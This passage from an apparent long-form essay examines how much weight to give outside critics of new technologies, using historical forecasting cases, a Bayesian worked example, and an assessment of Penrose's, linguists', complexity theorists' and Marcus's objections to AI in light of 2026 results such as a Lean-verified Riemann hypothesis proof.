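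*Epistemic trespassing* has critics. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This matters for new technologies, because if only people who work on cold fusion count as experts on it, most of the experts will be believers. Ballantyne allows an outsider to dismiss a field whose methods are worthless, such as astrology, but warns that outsiders often make that judgment too quickly. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know how to defer and to whom.

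### Contributing to a field and following it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to advance a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough only to discuss it intelligently with people who can advance it. Collins gained interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by studying the physicists for years, though he could not do their experiments or their mathematics.

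Credentials are a poor guide to either kind. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated sheep farms in Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism.

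They also argue that two groups can combine what they know as long as one can follow the other, so critics from neighbouring fields can still be useful. A chemist must understand the design of a molecular factory well enough to say which step the chemistry rules out, but doesn't have to be able to design one. Philip Moriarty met that standard in his long correspondence about diamond, but Richard Smalley did not meet it in his objection about fingers.

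*On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique, argues that Collins extends the category so far that activists, journalists and some science administrators all count as equals. The worry is reasonable here because a fluent critic can sound better informed than they are. One check is to ask the people building the technology whether they recognise their design in the critic's description.

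A critic's certainty is also a poor guide. Collins and Evans write that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people just outside a specialist group often become certain sooner than the specialists, because they hear simplified accounts. They give two examples from 1984 of tests that misled spectators. British engineers crashed a train into a flask for transporting spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. But other experts pointed out that the engineers had removed the wagon's wheels, and that the impact could have been worse with the wheels on. In California, government agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to resist fire. The plane burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists noted that the crash had been more severe than planned, and that much of the fuel had not burned and had helped to cool the flames.

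### Questions for critics and insiders

A funder who can't follow the technical argument can still check a few things about the person making it:

- Has the critic read the current design? An objection that names a particular component, temperature or step is a better sign than one about the whole idea.
- Has the critic answered the best reply? Gil Kalai, for example, has kept answering his opponents.
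- Does the critic have something to gain? Smalley was promoting a rival vision of nanotechnology, and some of fusion's critics had made their careers in fission.
- What has the critic predicted before? Collins and Evans suggest checking for unreliable past claims, and for contradictions between the new claim and the speaker's other statements.

Insiders should face the same questions. They know the design but may know little about the customers, and many of them are raising money. Fusion companies have a more direct stake in their forecasts than most of their critics do.

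A person's stake in a technology can also make their criticism of it more believable, because people rarely volunteer conclusions that hurt them. Victor Yngve led a machine translation group, so when he accepted that the existing systems were useless without editing, his admission deserved more weight than the same judgment from a rival.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Many people believe that eminent critics of new technologies have a terrible record. In *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord says that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but that we shouldn't bet our lives on them because "their track record just isn't good enough for that". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.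 Both use the same three stories, about Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to both writers, largely agrees with their conclusions but finds the stories weaker evidence than they look.

Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to *The Times*, as quoted in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that anyone hoping to get power from transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". His exact words are uncertain. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, has "the merest moonshine", and a cable in the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) has a third wording.

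Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at light atoms. According to *The Times*, he accepted that one collision could release far more energy than the proton supplied, but said that on average the process would not yield energy. The arithmetic supports him. *Nature* reported that the latest apparatus gave each proton up to 0.7 MeV. Splitting a lithium nucleus releases about 17 MeV, so about one proton in 25 would have had to split a nucleus to break even. In practice fewer than one in a million did.

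His objection was therefore correct for proton beams, but his wording covered every way of transforming atoms. A few sentences before the moonshine remark, the *Nature* report calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". Nuclei don't repel neutrons, so a reaction in which each neutron releases more than one new neutron can keep itself going. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of this chain reaction in London that month, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford's objection is best classed as upheld in part.

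The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew better and was hiding the prospect of a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the release of the atom's energy before people had learned to live in peace. But Rutherford's reasoning about proton beams was sound, so the remark can be explained without a hidden motive. Ord notes that if Jenkin is right, the public still could not rely on what the leading authority said. The reply is that this lesson applies mainly when experts have a reason to conceal a danger.

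Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning", but adds in a footnote that the timing is disputed and that Rutherford's pessimism had provoked Szilard. According to the reply, the provocation makes the failed forecast less surprising. A commenter objected that it makes the story a better example of unpredictability, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery. The commenter has the better argument, but one unpredictable discovery is little evidence of how often experts are wrong.

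The Fermi story is from 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about Szilard's chain reaction, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi called it a remote possibility, then put the chance at 10%. Rabi said that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor.

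One event cannot show that an estimate of 10% was wrong. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated possibilities, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Judging Fermi as a forecaster would require many of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. He also had good reason to be unsure whether a chain reaction was possible. He later recalled that a slightly higher or lower probability of releasing neutrons could have decided the matter, and in early 1939 nobody had measured that probability well enough.

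The story is better evidence of poor communication than of a mistaken infeasibility claim, because Fermi never said that a chain reaction was impossible. Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean much less than 10%. As another commenter on the reply pointed out, if experts routinely describe a 10% chance this way, the public cannot learn from them whether a technology might be close.

The evidence about Wright is weaker. In 1908 he told a French flying club that he had said to his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The reply suggests that he may have embellished the story or been frustrated when he made the remark. The 1901 remark was also private. Ord adds that a "staggering" list of eminent scientists dismissed flight. The reply examines the first and last quotations on one such list and reports good support only for the first. The most famous line attributed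 to Simon Newcomb is probably not his.

All three men were insiders, or as close as anyone could be at the time, so their mistakes are not evidence about critics from neighbouring fields.

### Why lists of mistakes mislead

Even if all three stories were perfectly clear, they would be weak evidence of how often pessimists are wrong, because people went looking for mistakes. Suppose experts have made 10,000 pessimistic forecasts and 99% of them were correct. A writer who needs four good stories would still have 100 mistakes to choose from. The writer could also find four if 99% of the forecasts were wrong, so finding them is almost no evidence of which is true.

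A random sample would be different, because the chance of drawing four wrong forecasts would depend on what share of all forecasts are wrong. That chance would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if 1% are wrong, and 0.99⁴, or about 96%, if 99% are wrong.

Correct objections are also harder to find. After a technology succeeds, people look up who doubted it, but few do the same for a project that failed quietly. Newcomb correctly expected Samuel Langley's flying machine to fail, but hardly anyone quotes him for that. The most effective objections may go unrecorded, because a funder reads them and turns the project down.

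The same bias can work against outsiders. Ballantyne's examples are well-known people who embarrassed themselves in someone else's field, and a search for such people will not turn up the many outsiders who were right. *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes Luke Muehlhauser as saying that most arguments about long-range forecasting are "purely anecdotal", with each side listing the forecasts that suit it. The disputes over nanotechnology, perceptrons and fusion are famous partly because the two sides argued so publicly, so counting the verdicts would not give a base rate either.

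Ord mainly needs to show that confident experts are sometimes wrong about important technologies, and a few good hand-picked cases are enough for that. Another reader of the reply pointed out that such cases can also set a minimum for how often experts are surprised. If history contains only 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, the rate is at least 2%. That may be too high to ignore if a technology could kill a great many people.

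### Armstrong and Sotala's count

A systematic count avoids some of these problems. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers compiled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range, and labelled 62 expert and 33 non-expert.

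The experts' predicted dates were often 50 years apart. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years after the forecast, made in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts. They also rejected a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

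The finding rests on so few predictions that the true share of non-experts choosing 16 to 25 years could be anywhere from about 15 percentage points below the experts' share to 26 points above it. Armstrong and Sotala also compared only the dates people predicted, not their accuracy. They acknowledge that experts might still be more accurate, and most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived in 2012.

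The categories don't match the question about outsiders either. "Expert" included software developers as well as AI researchers, and "non-expert" meant journalists, writers and amateurs. A physicist or philosopher who criticised AI has no category of their own. Critics who said AI was impossible gave no date, so they were not among the 95. Armstrong and Sotala say that physicists and mathematicians are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, but they base this on earlier research on expert judgment, not their own data.

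That research does give a reason to be cautious about everyone's forecasts. Experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly find out whether they were right, but a feasibility forecast is about something new, and the answer may take decades.

Larger studies of technology forecasts would help us judge outsider objections only if they recorded whether each forecaster worked on the technology. A good study would start with a list of proposals made in a given year, such as all the applications to one funding agency. The researchers would find every published objection to them, record what each critic worked on, and score the results without knowing who had said what. Starting from successful technologies is easier, but it shows only how often critics object to projects that succeed, and a funder also needs to know how often they object to projects that fail.

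### How far an objection should move the odds

An invented example shows why both rates matter. Suppose that 10% of proposals succeed, and that critics object to 90% of the failures and 60% of the successes. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Critics object | No objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fail | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Of the 870 proposals that drew an objection, 60 succeeded, or about 7%. Of the 130 that did not, 40 succeeded, or about 31%. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

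P(success | objection) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07

These critics were right in 93% of their objections, mainly because most proposals fail anyway. They have a bad reputation because their 60 mistaken objections covered most of the technologies that worked. An objection lowered the chance of success only from 10% to 7%. The lack of an objection was more informative, since these critics rarely let a bad proposal pass, but only if they had looked at the proposal.

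A more selective critic would deserve more attention. If someone objected to half of the failures and 5% of the successes, an objection would lower the chance of success from 10% to about 1%. A critic who objected to 90% of both failures and successes would be right 90% of the time, but their objections would leave the chance at 10%.

The starting success rate matters just as much. If half of all proposals succeeded, an objection from the first group of critics would lower the chance of success from 50% to 40%. A second objection counts in full only if the second critic reached it independently. In the original example, two independent objections would lower the chance to about 5%, but the chance would stay at 7% if the second critic was repeating the first.

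Whether 7% is small depends on the decision. An investor with better options can reasonably turn the project down. But if the technology would be dangerous, a government should probably still prepare for it, for the reason Rabi gave Fermi.

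## Weighing objections from other fields to claims about AI capabilities

The fact that someone objects rarely changes the odds much, so an objection's weight depends mostly on its argument. Critics from other fields have made four well-known arguments against AI. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that no computer can match a mathematician's insight. Linguists argued that a program trained on text cannot learn what the text means. A group of cognitive scientists published a proof that nobody can produce human-like cognition by learning from data in any reasonable time. The most common objection is that AI makes too many mistakes and earns too little to justify its cost. AI systems did enough in 2026 to test parts of these arguments.

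### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference, exact enough for a computer to check every proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". F cannot prove G(F), but anyone who knows that F is consistent can see that G(F) is true.

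According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind is therefore not a computer. Penrose developed the idea in two books and defended it in a reply to nine critics. In that reply, Penrose (1996) gave his strongest version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures every method of proof that people can in principle use.
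2. Mathematicians trust their methods, so they would accept that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. Add to F the statement "F captures our methods", and call the result F′. On the same supposition, F′ is sound too.
4. Mathematicians can therefore see that G(F′) is true.
5. F′ cannot prove G(F′), although it was supposed to include everything mathematicians could work out from the supposition.
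6. The supposition is therefore false, and the same reasoning defeats any other system put in place of F.

Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not computation, partly because a computer program that outputs mathematical truths is equivalent to a formal system. Unlike Dreyfus, whose evidence concerned programs that follow explicit rules, he meant his argument to cover every possible program, so faster hardware and better training do not answer it.

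The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best reply, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He first considered a simpler version of the argument, in which mathematicians inspect F and see that it is sound. But F might be as complicated as a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network with no recognisable axioms, and nobody could inspect it and certify that it proves only truths. If we are such a system, Gödel's theorem implies that we cannot prove our own consistency, which seems to be our situation.

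Chalmers challenged the six-step version of Penrose's argument by attacking its assumption that mathematicians know they are sound. His objection applies to any thinker, computer or not, that considers the sentence S, "I do not believe S." If the thinker believes S, then S is false and the thinker has made a mistake. A thinker who is certain of never making mistakes can therefore conclude that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so the thinker now believes S. The contradiction arises without assuming that the thinker is a computer, so Penrose seems to have blamed the wrong assumption.

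Penrose answered by limiting what the thinker may assert to claims that a particular computation never halts. S is not a claim of that kind, so the contradiction disappears. It is less clear whether his argument survives the restriction, because it still requires the thinker to reason about its own soundness. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that a formal version requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about those same notions. In a suitable system, Koellner could prove Gödel's more cautious conclusion that either no machine can capture the mind or some mathematical questions are beyond any proof, but Penrose needs the first alternative on its own.

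Other critics pointed out that mathematicians make errors. Penrose replied that they can correct them, and that his argument is about what people can understand in principle. This reply makes the argument more defensible but less relevant to AI. He conceded that real mathematicians might be computational even if the ideal they aim for is not, though he found this hard to believe. If they are, a machine could equal every mathematician who has ever lived without contradicting his argument.

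### What the proofs of 2026 answer

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

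- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The proof was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. It counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In October OpenAI had released 372 results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as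 solved in special cases.

The Riemann hypothesis is closer to Penrose's argument than it looks, because it is equivalent to a claim that a certain computation never halts. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ)

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program could test one number after another and stop at the first failure. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that it would run for ever, which is exactly the type of statement to which Penrose limited his argument.

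Even so, the proof doesn't answer Penrose. It was carried out inside one formal system, Lean's, and he never denied that a computer could find proofs inside a system. Refuting his argument requires finding a flaw in its reasoning, such as the one Chalmers proposed, and proving more theorems can't do that. But nobody has produced a mathematical truth that people can see and machines cannot. G(F) isn't an example when F is a known system, because a machine can also add "F is consistent" as an axiom and prove G(F) from it. Something similar happened in November. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, a formal proof based on set theory also shows that two of the checkers never accept a false proof. People went outside Lean's logic to vouch for it, but that step was also formal. Penrose would reply that no fixed rule covers every such step.

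In his practical forecasts, Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" he had written for a fictional robot mathematician, or that ordinary AI methods could lead to an intelligent machine that does mathematics. Language models now hold such conversations and settle questions that mathematicians could not. He also expected that a computer without understanding would usually be found out "eventually" if the questions were sensitive enough, but that forecast is too vague to score.

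Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that people have misread the Riemann result. He points out that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and believes that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge himself says he steered the search, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The October results are a better test of what AI can do alone, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

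Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372, about 21%, so most weren't lucky finds of a single counterexample either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model had found new uses for it in two "deeply creative" solutions to problems unrelated to each other.

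### Bender and Koller on meaning from text

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller are computational linguists, so they were close outsiders to the teams building language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends by it. A model that learns by predicting words is trained only on form, so they argued that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

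They illustrated this with a story. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. This works for small talk, but then the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with actual objects or animals, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

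Bender and Koller also tried real prompts on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It gave useless advice about the bear and could not complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that no language model trained only on text could do this sum.

That prediction failed almost at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, got two-digit additions right every time if the prompt included some examples. Current models also produce sensible advice about bears, which usually begins with a warning not to fight.

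Correct answers don't prove understanding, as a defender can reasonably say, since text contains many sums and much advice about bears. But that means Bender and Koller chose the wrong tests. A stronger reply to them is that the best way to predict text may be to build an internal model of whatever the text describes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with the board game Othello. They trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network worked out the board from form alone. The researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

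Othello is a favourable case, because the list of moves fully determines the position. Text leaves out much of the world, and the octopus could never learn what a coconut tastes like by reading. Whether meaning requires what text leaves out depends on how meaning is defined. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text does reveal. The strict claim also applies to fewer systems each year, because developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

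### The failures Chomsky and his co-authors predicted

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times. They argued that children acquire a grammar from very little data because the mind comes prepared for certain kinds of language, whereas machine learning programs pick up statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. They wrote that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, because they cannot tell the possible from the impossible.

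The essay is useful because it gives examples. One is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. The essay warned that a program may well take it to mean that John won't talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Current models interpret the sentence correctly and explain that John is the person being talked to.

Chomsky had been using the sentence since the 1980s, so a model could have memorised the answer. Fresh material is a better test, so Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025) wrote new sentences and invented small languages for *Large Linguistic Models*. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 could diagram sentences with clauses nested inside one another and work out the rules governing sounds in the invented languages. This counts against the essay's claim that such programs cannot explain the rules of syntax.

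The co-authors also used the example of a falling apple. They wrote that a real explanation gives the reason any such object would fall, while machine learning only predicts that this one will. Current models explain gravity and can describe what would happen without it. The October proofs are stronger evidence, because most of them prove or disprove a general statement, and proving one shows that no exception can exist.

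The essay also cited ChatGPT's refusal to take a moral position on altering the climate of Mars as evidence that it could not reason morally. The refusal was weak evidence, since OpenAI had trained the model to avoid such opinions.

The argument about impossible languages has held up better. Chomsky holds that people cannot naturally acquire certain languages, such as one whose grammar depends on counting words, and that language models learn them just as easily as real ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) trained small models on English altered in unnatural ways, such as placing the marker for a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions. But *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with more languages and found that in most cases a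 similar model learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

Chomsky was also right that children need far less data than language models. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion word fragments. This difference is good evidence that models don't learn language as children do, but it doesn't limit what models can do once they have learned language.

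### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made the most sweeping of these claims in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They wrote that they had formally proved that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large instances. They concluded that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

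They imagine an engineer who may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that beats chance:

P[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a randomly drawn situation, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in it, and B is the set of all available behaviours. The first term on the right is the score for guessing, and ε is a margin that may be small but must not shrink too quickly as situations get more complex.

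The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard:

1. Suppose that the engineer had a fast method that always found such a program if one existed.
2. She could then tell apart two kinds of data: data that some short program predicts perfectly, and data on which no short program beats chance.
3. An earlier theorem shows that telling these apart is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
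4. A fast method would therefore solve all of those problems quickly with the help of random choices. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, although nobody has proved it.

Collecting data is not the obstacle. By a standard result, a program that fits all of

m = (K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases, except with probability δ. For programs of 1,000 bits, an error rate of 10% and a 1% risk of being misled, about 7,000 examples are enough. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length to search, and the theorem implies that no shortcut works for every possible set of data.

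The proof's weak point is that it requires the engineer's method to succeed on every possible set of data, including data designed to hide its pattern. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that this relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. Human behaviour is one particular source, with a great deal of structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that such behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case, and account for each learning method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others.

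The proof uses no facts about people. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced by "the correct labels for photographs of cats and dogs", yet programs learned to label such photographs years ago. In an older example, *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1992) proved that no fast method can always find the right weights for even a tiny network of threshold units, under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. Engineers can still train networks with billions of weights because they don't need a method that always works.

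The theorem therefore resembles the perceptron theorems in seeming correct about the problem it defines, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about AI. That conclusion might still be true for other reasons, since nobody has built a system that matches people at everything.

### Reliability and profits

Marcus accepts that the Riemann result is "truly, genuinely amazing", but says that current AI is not trustworthy enough for many applications and not profitable enough to justify the investment. These claims are about reliability and profitability, so a proof in pure mathematics is weak evidence against them. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem does not help anyone prepare a company's tax return.

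The argument at its strongest is about checking. Suppose that each attempt by a model costs a, that checking it costs c, and that a fraction q of attempts are correct. If the check catches every mistake, the cost of one correct answer is

(a + c) / q

Checking takes little effort when a computer does it, so even a low success rate can be worthwhile. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, including them brings the total to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for an open problem in mathematics.

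Using a model costs much more when a person has to check its answers. If an attempt costs $1, half an hour of an employee's time costs $30 and the model is right 90% of the time, each correct answer costs about $34. An employee who could have done the job in half an hour would have been cheaper. Raising the success rate to 99% only lowers the cost to about $31, because the employee still has to check everything. The large saving comes when people can safely stop checking, or when the job takes far longer to do than to check. ALPAC described the same problem with machine translation, which editors had to correct.

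Mathematics shows how much difference an easy check makes. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that several AI results without a Lean certificate had been withdrawn, but none with one had needed to be. Only 42% of the 372 October results came with a complete certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of them and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he seems to be right.

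Software security falls in between, since a programmer can often confirm a reported flaw by triggering it. *Q* (2026), an August research note on how much AI has accelerated discovery, found that AI was credited with most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, but only a small share of the rise for Firefox and Microsoft products. The most severe categories of flaw grew more slowly, as did the lists of flaws that attackers use. AI is clearly producing more discoveries in this field, but they are less important than their number suggests.

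The business evidence is weaker still. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Even a small effect would count, so most firms apparently have nothing to show in their accounts. But the figure counts firms, so it would stay flat even if the firms that already benefited were gaining much more. It also relies on managers' beliefs about AI's effects, which people judge badly. In a trial with the tools of early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

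Some economists have quantified this doubt. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their cost by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, a forecast that can be checked in 2034. The estimate relies on studies of early AI tools and is sensitive to their results. If AI affected twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be four times as large.

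Practical benefits may also take time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. This is plausible, but advocates of unprofitable technologies usually say the same thing. The question of cost has to stay open until the investments have had time to pay off or fail.

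### Tests that critics named and tests that moved

| Objection | Stage | Failure named in advance | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical understanding is not computation (Penrose) | Physically possible | None | The argument relies on a disputed assumption | Open |
| A computer cannot hold a fluent, intelligent dialogue (Penrose, 1996) | Works reliably | Such a dialogue | Language models hold them | Refuted |
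| Text alone cannot teach meaning (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Physically possible | None that settles it | The answer depends on the definition of meaning | Open |
| No pure language model can add three and five (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Shown once | The sum | GPT-3 could add | Refuted |
| Machine learning cannot explain syntax and may misread the "stubborn" sentence (Chomsky and co-authors, 2023) | Works reliably | The sentence | Models read it correctly and explain why | Refuted |
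| Language models do not separate possible from impossible languages (Chomsky and co-authors, 2023) | Works reliably | Equal ease of learning | Experiments on small models disagree | Open |
| No fast method can learn from every possible source of data (van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) | Physically possible | None | The proof stands if the usual assumption about NP is true | Upheld |
| Learning human-like cognition is therefore intractable (van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) | Physically possible | None | The proof does not cover actual human behaviour | Open |
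| AI is not trustworthy enough for many uses (Marcus, 2026) | Works reliably | None | Certified proofs have held up; some uncertified ones failed | Upheld in part |
| AI is not profitable enough to justify the investment (Marcus, 2026) | Affordable | None | Most firms report no effect on profit so far; the investments are recent | Open |

AI systems have since overcome most of the concrete failures that critics named, usually within a few years. The broader claims survive mainly because no single achievement could refute them. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim is the extreme case, because no performance can count against it if every impressive system is a decoy.

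Critics set new tests for AI soon after the Riemann proof. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who said, less than a week later, that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Few mathematicians have come up with such a question either. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share and understand and that gives them insight. By that definition, AI has not yet proved the hypothesis.

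Their complaint has some substance. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his original figure of 250,000 was a joke. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. But the difficulty of learning from a proof doesn't justify a critic's mistaken claim that a machine couldn't find one.

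A new test can be legitimate if the critic proposing it never proposed the old one, or if the old one was a poor measure. Critics can avoid suspicion of evasion by committing to a test in advance. In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list includes writing long programs without bugs and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

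## Weighing objections from other fields to AI timelines

A single demonstration can refute the claim that AI will never do a task, and a sound proof could establish it, but neither is a way to predict when AI will do the task. A critic who doubts that AI will do a job by 2030 needs to estimate how much work remains, how fast it is going, and what might change the pace. Outsiders can sometimes do this without knowing a technology's design. For example, they could see that early AI leaders kept missing their predicted dates, or that fusion still has no power plant four years after its first energy gain in a laboratory.

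Arguments about AI timelines also conflate three events: a model becoming able to do a task (capability), organisations using it for that task (deployment), and that use showing up in output or profits (economic effect). Evidence that companies adopt AI slowly bears on deployment and economic effect, but may have no bearing on capability.

### The 2022 tournament

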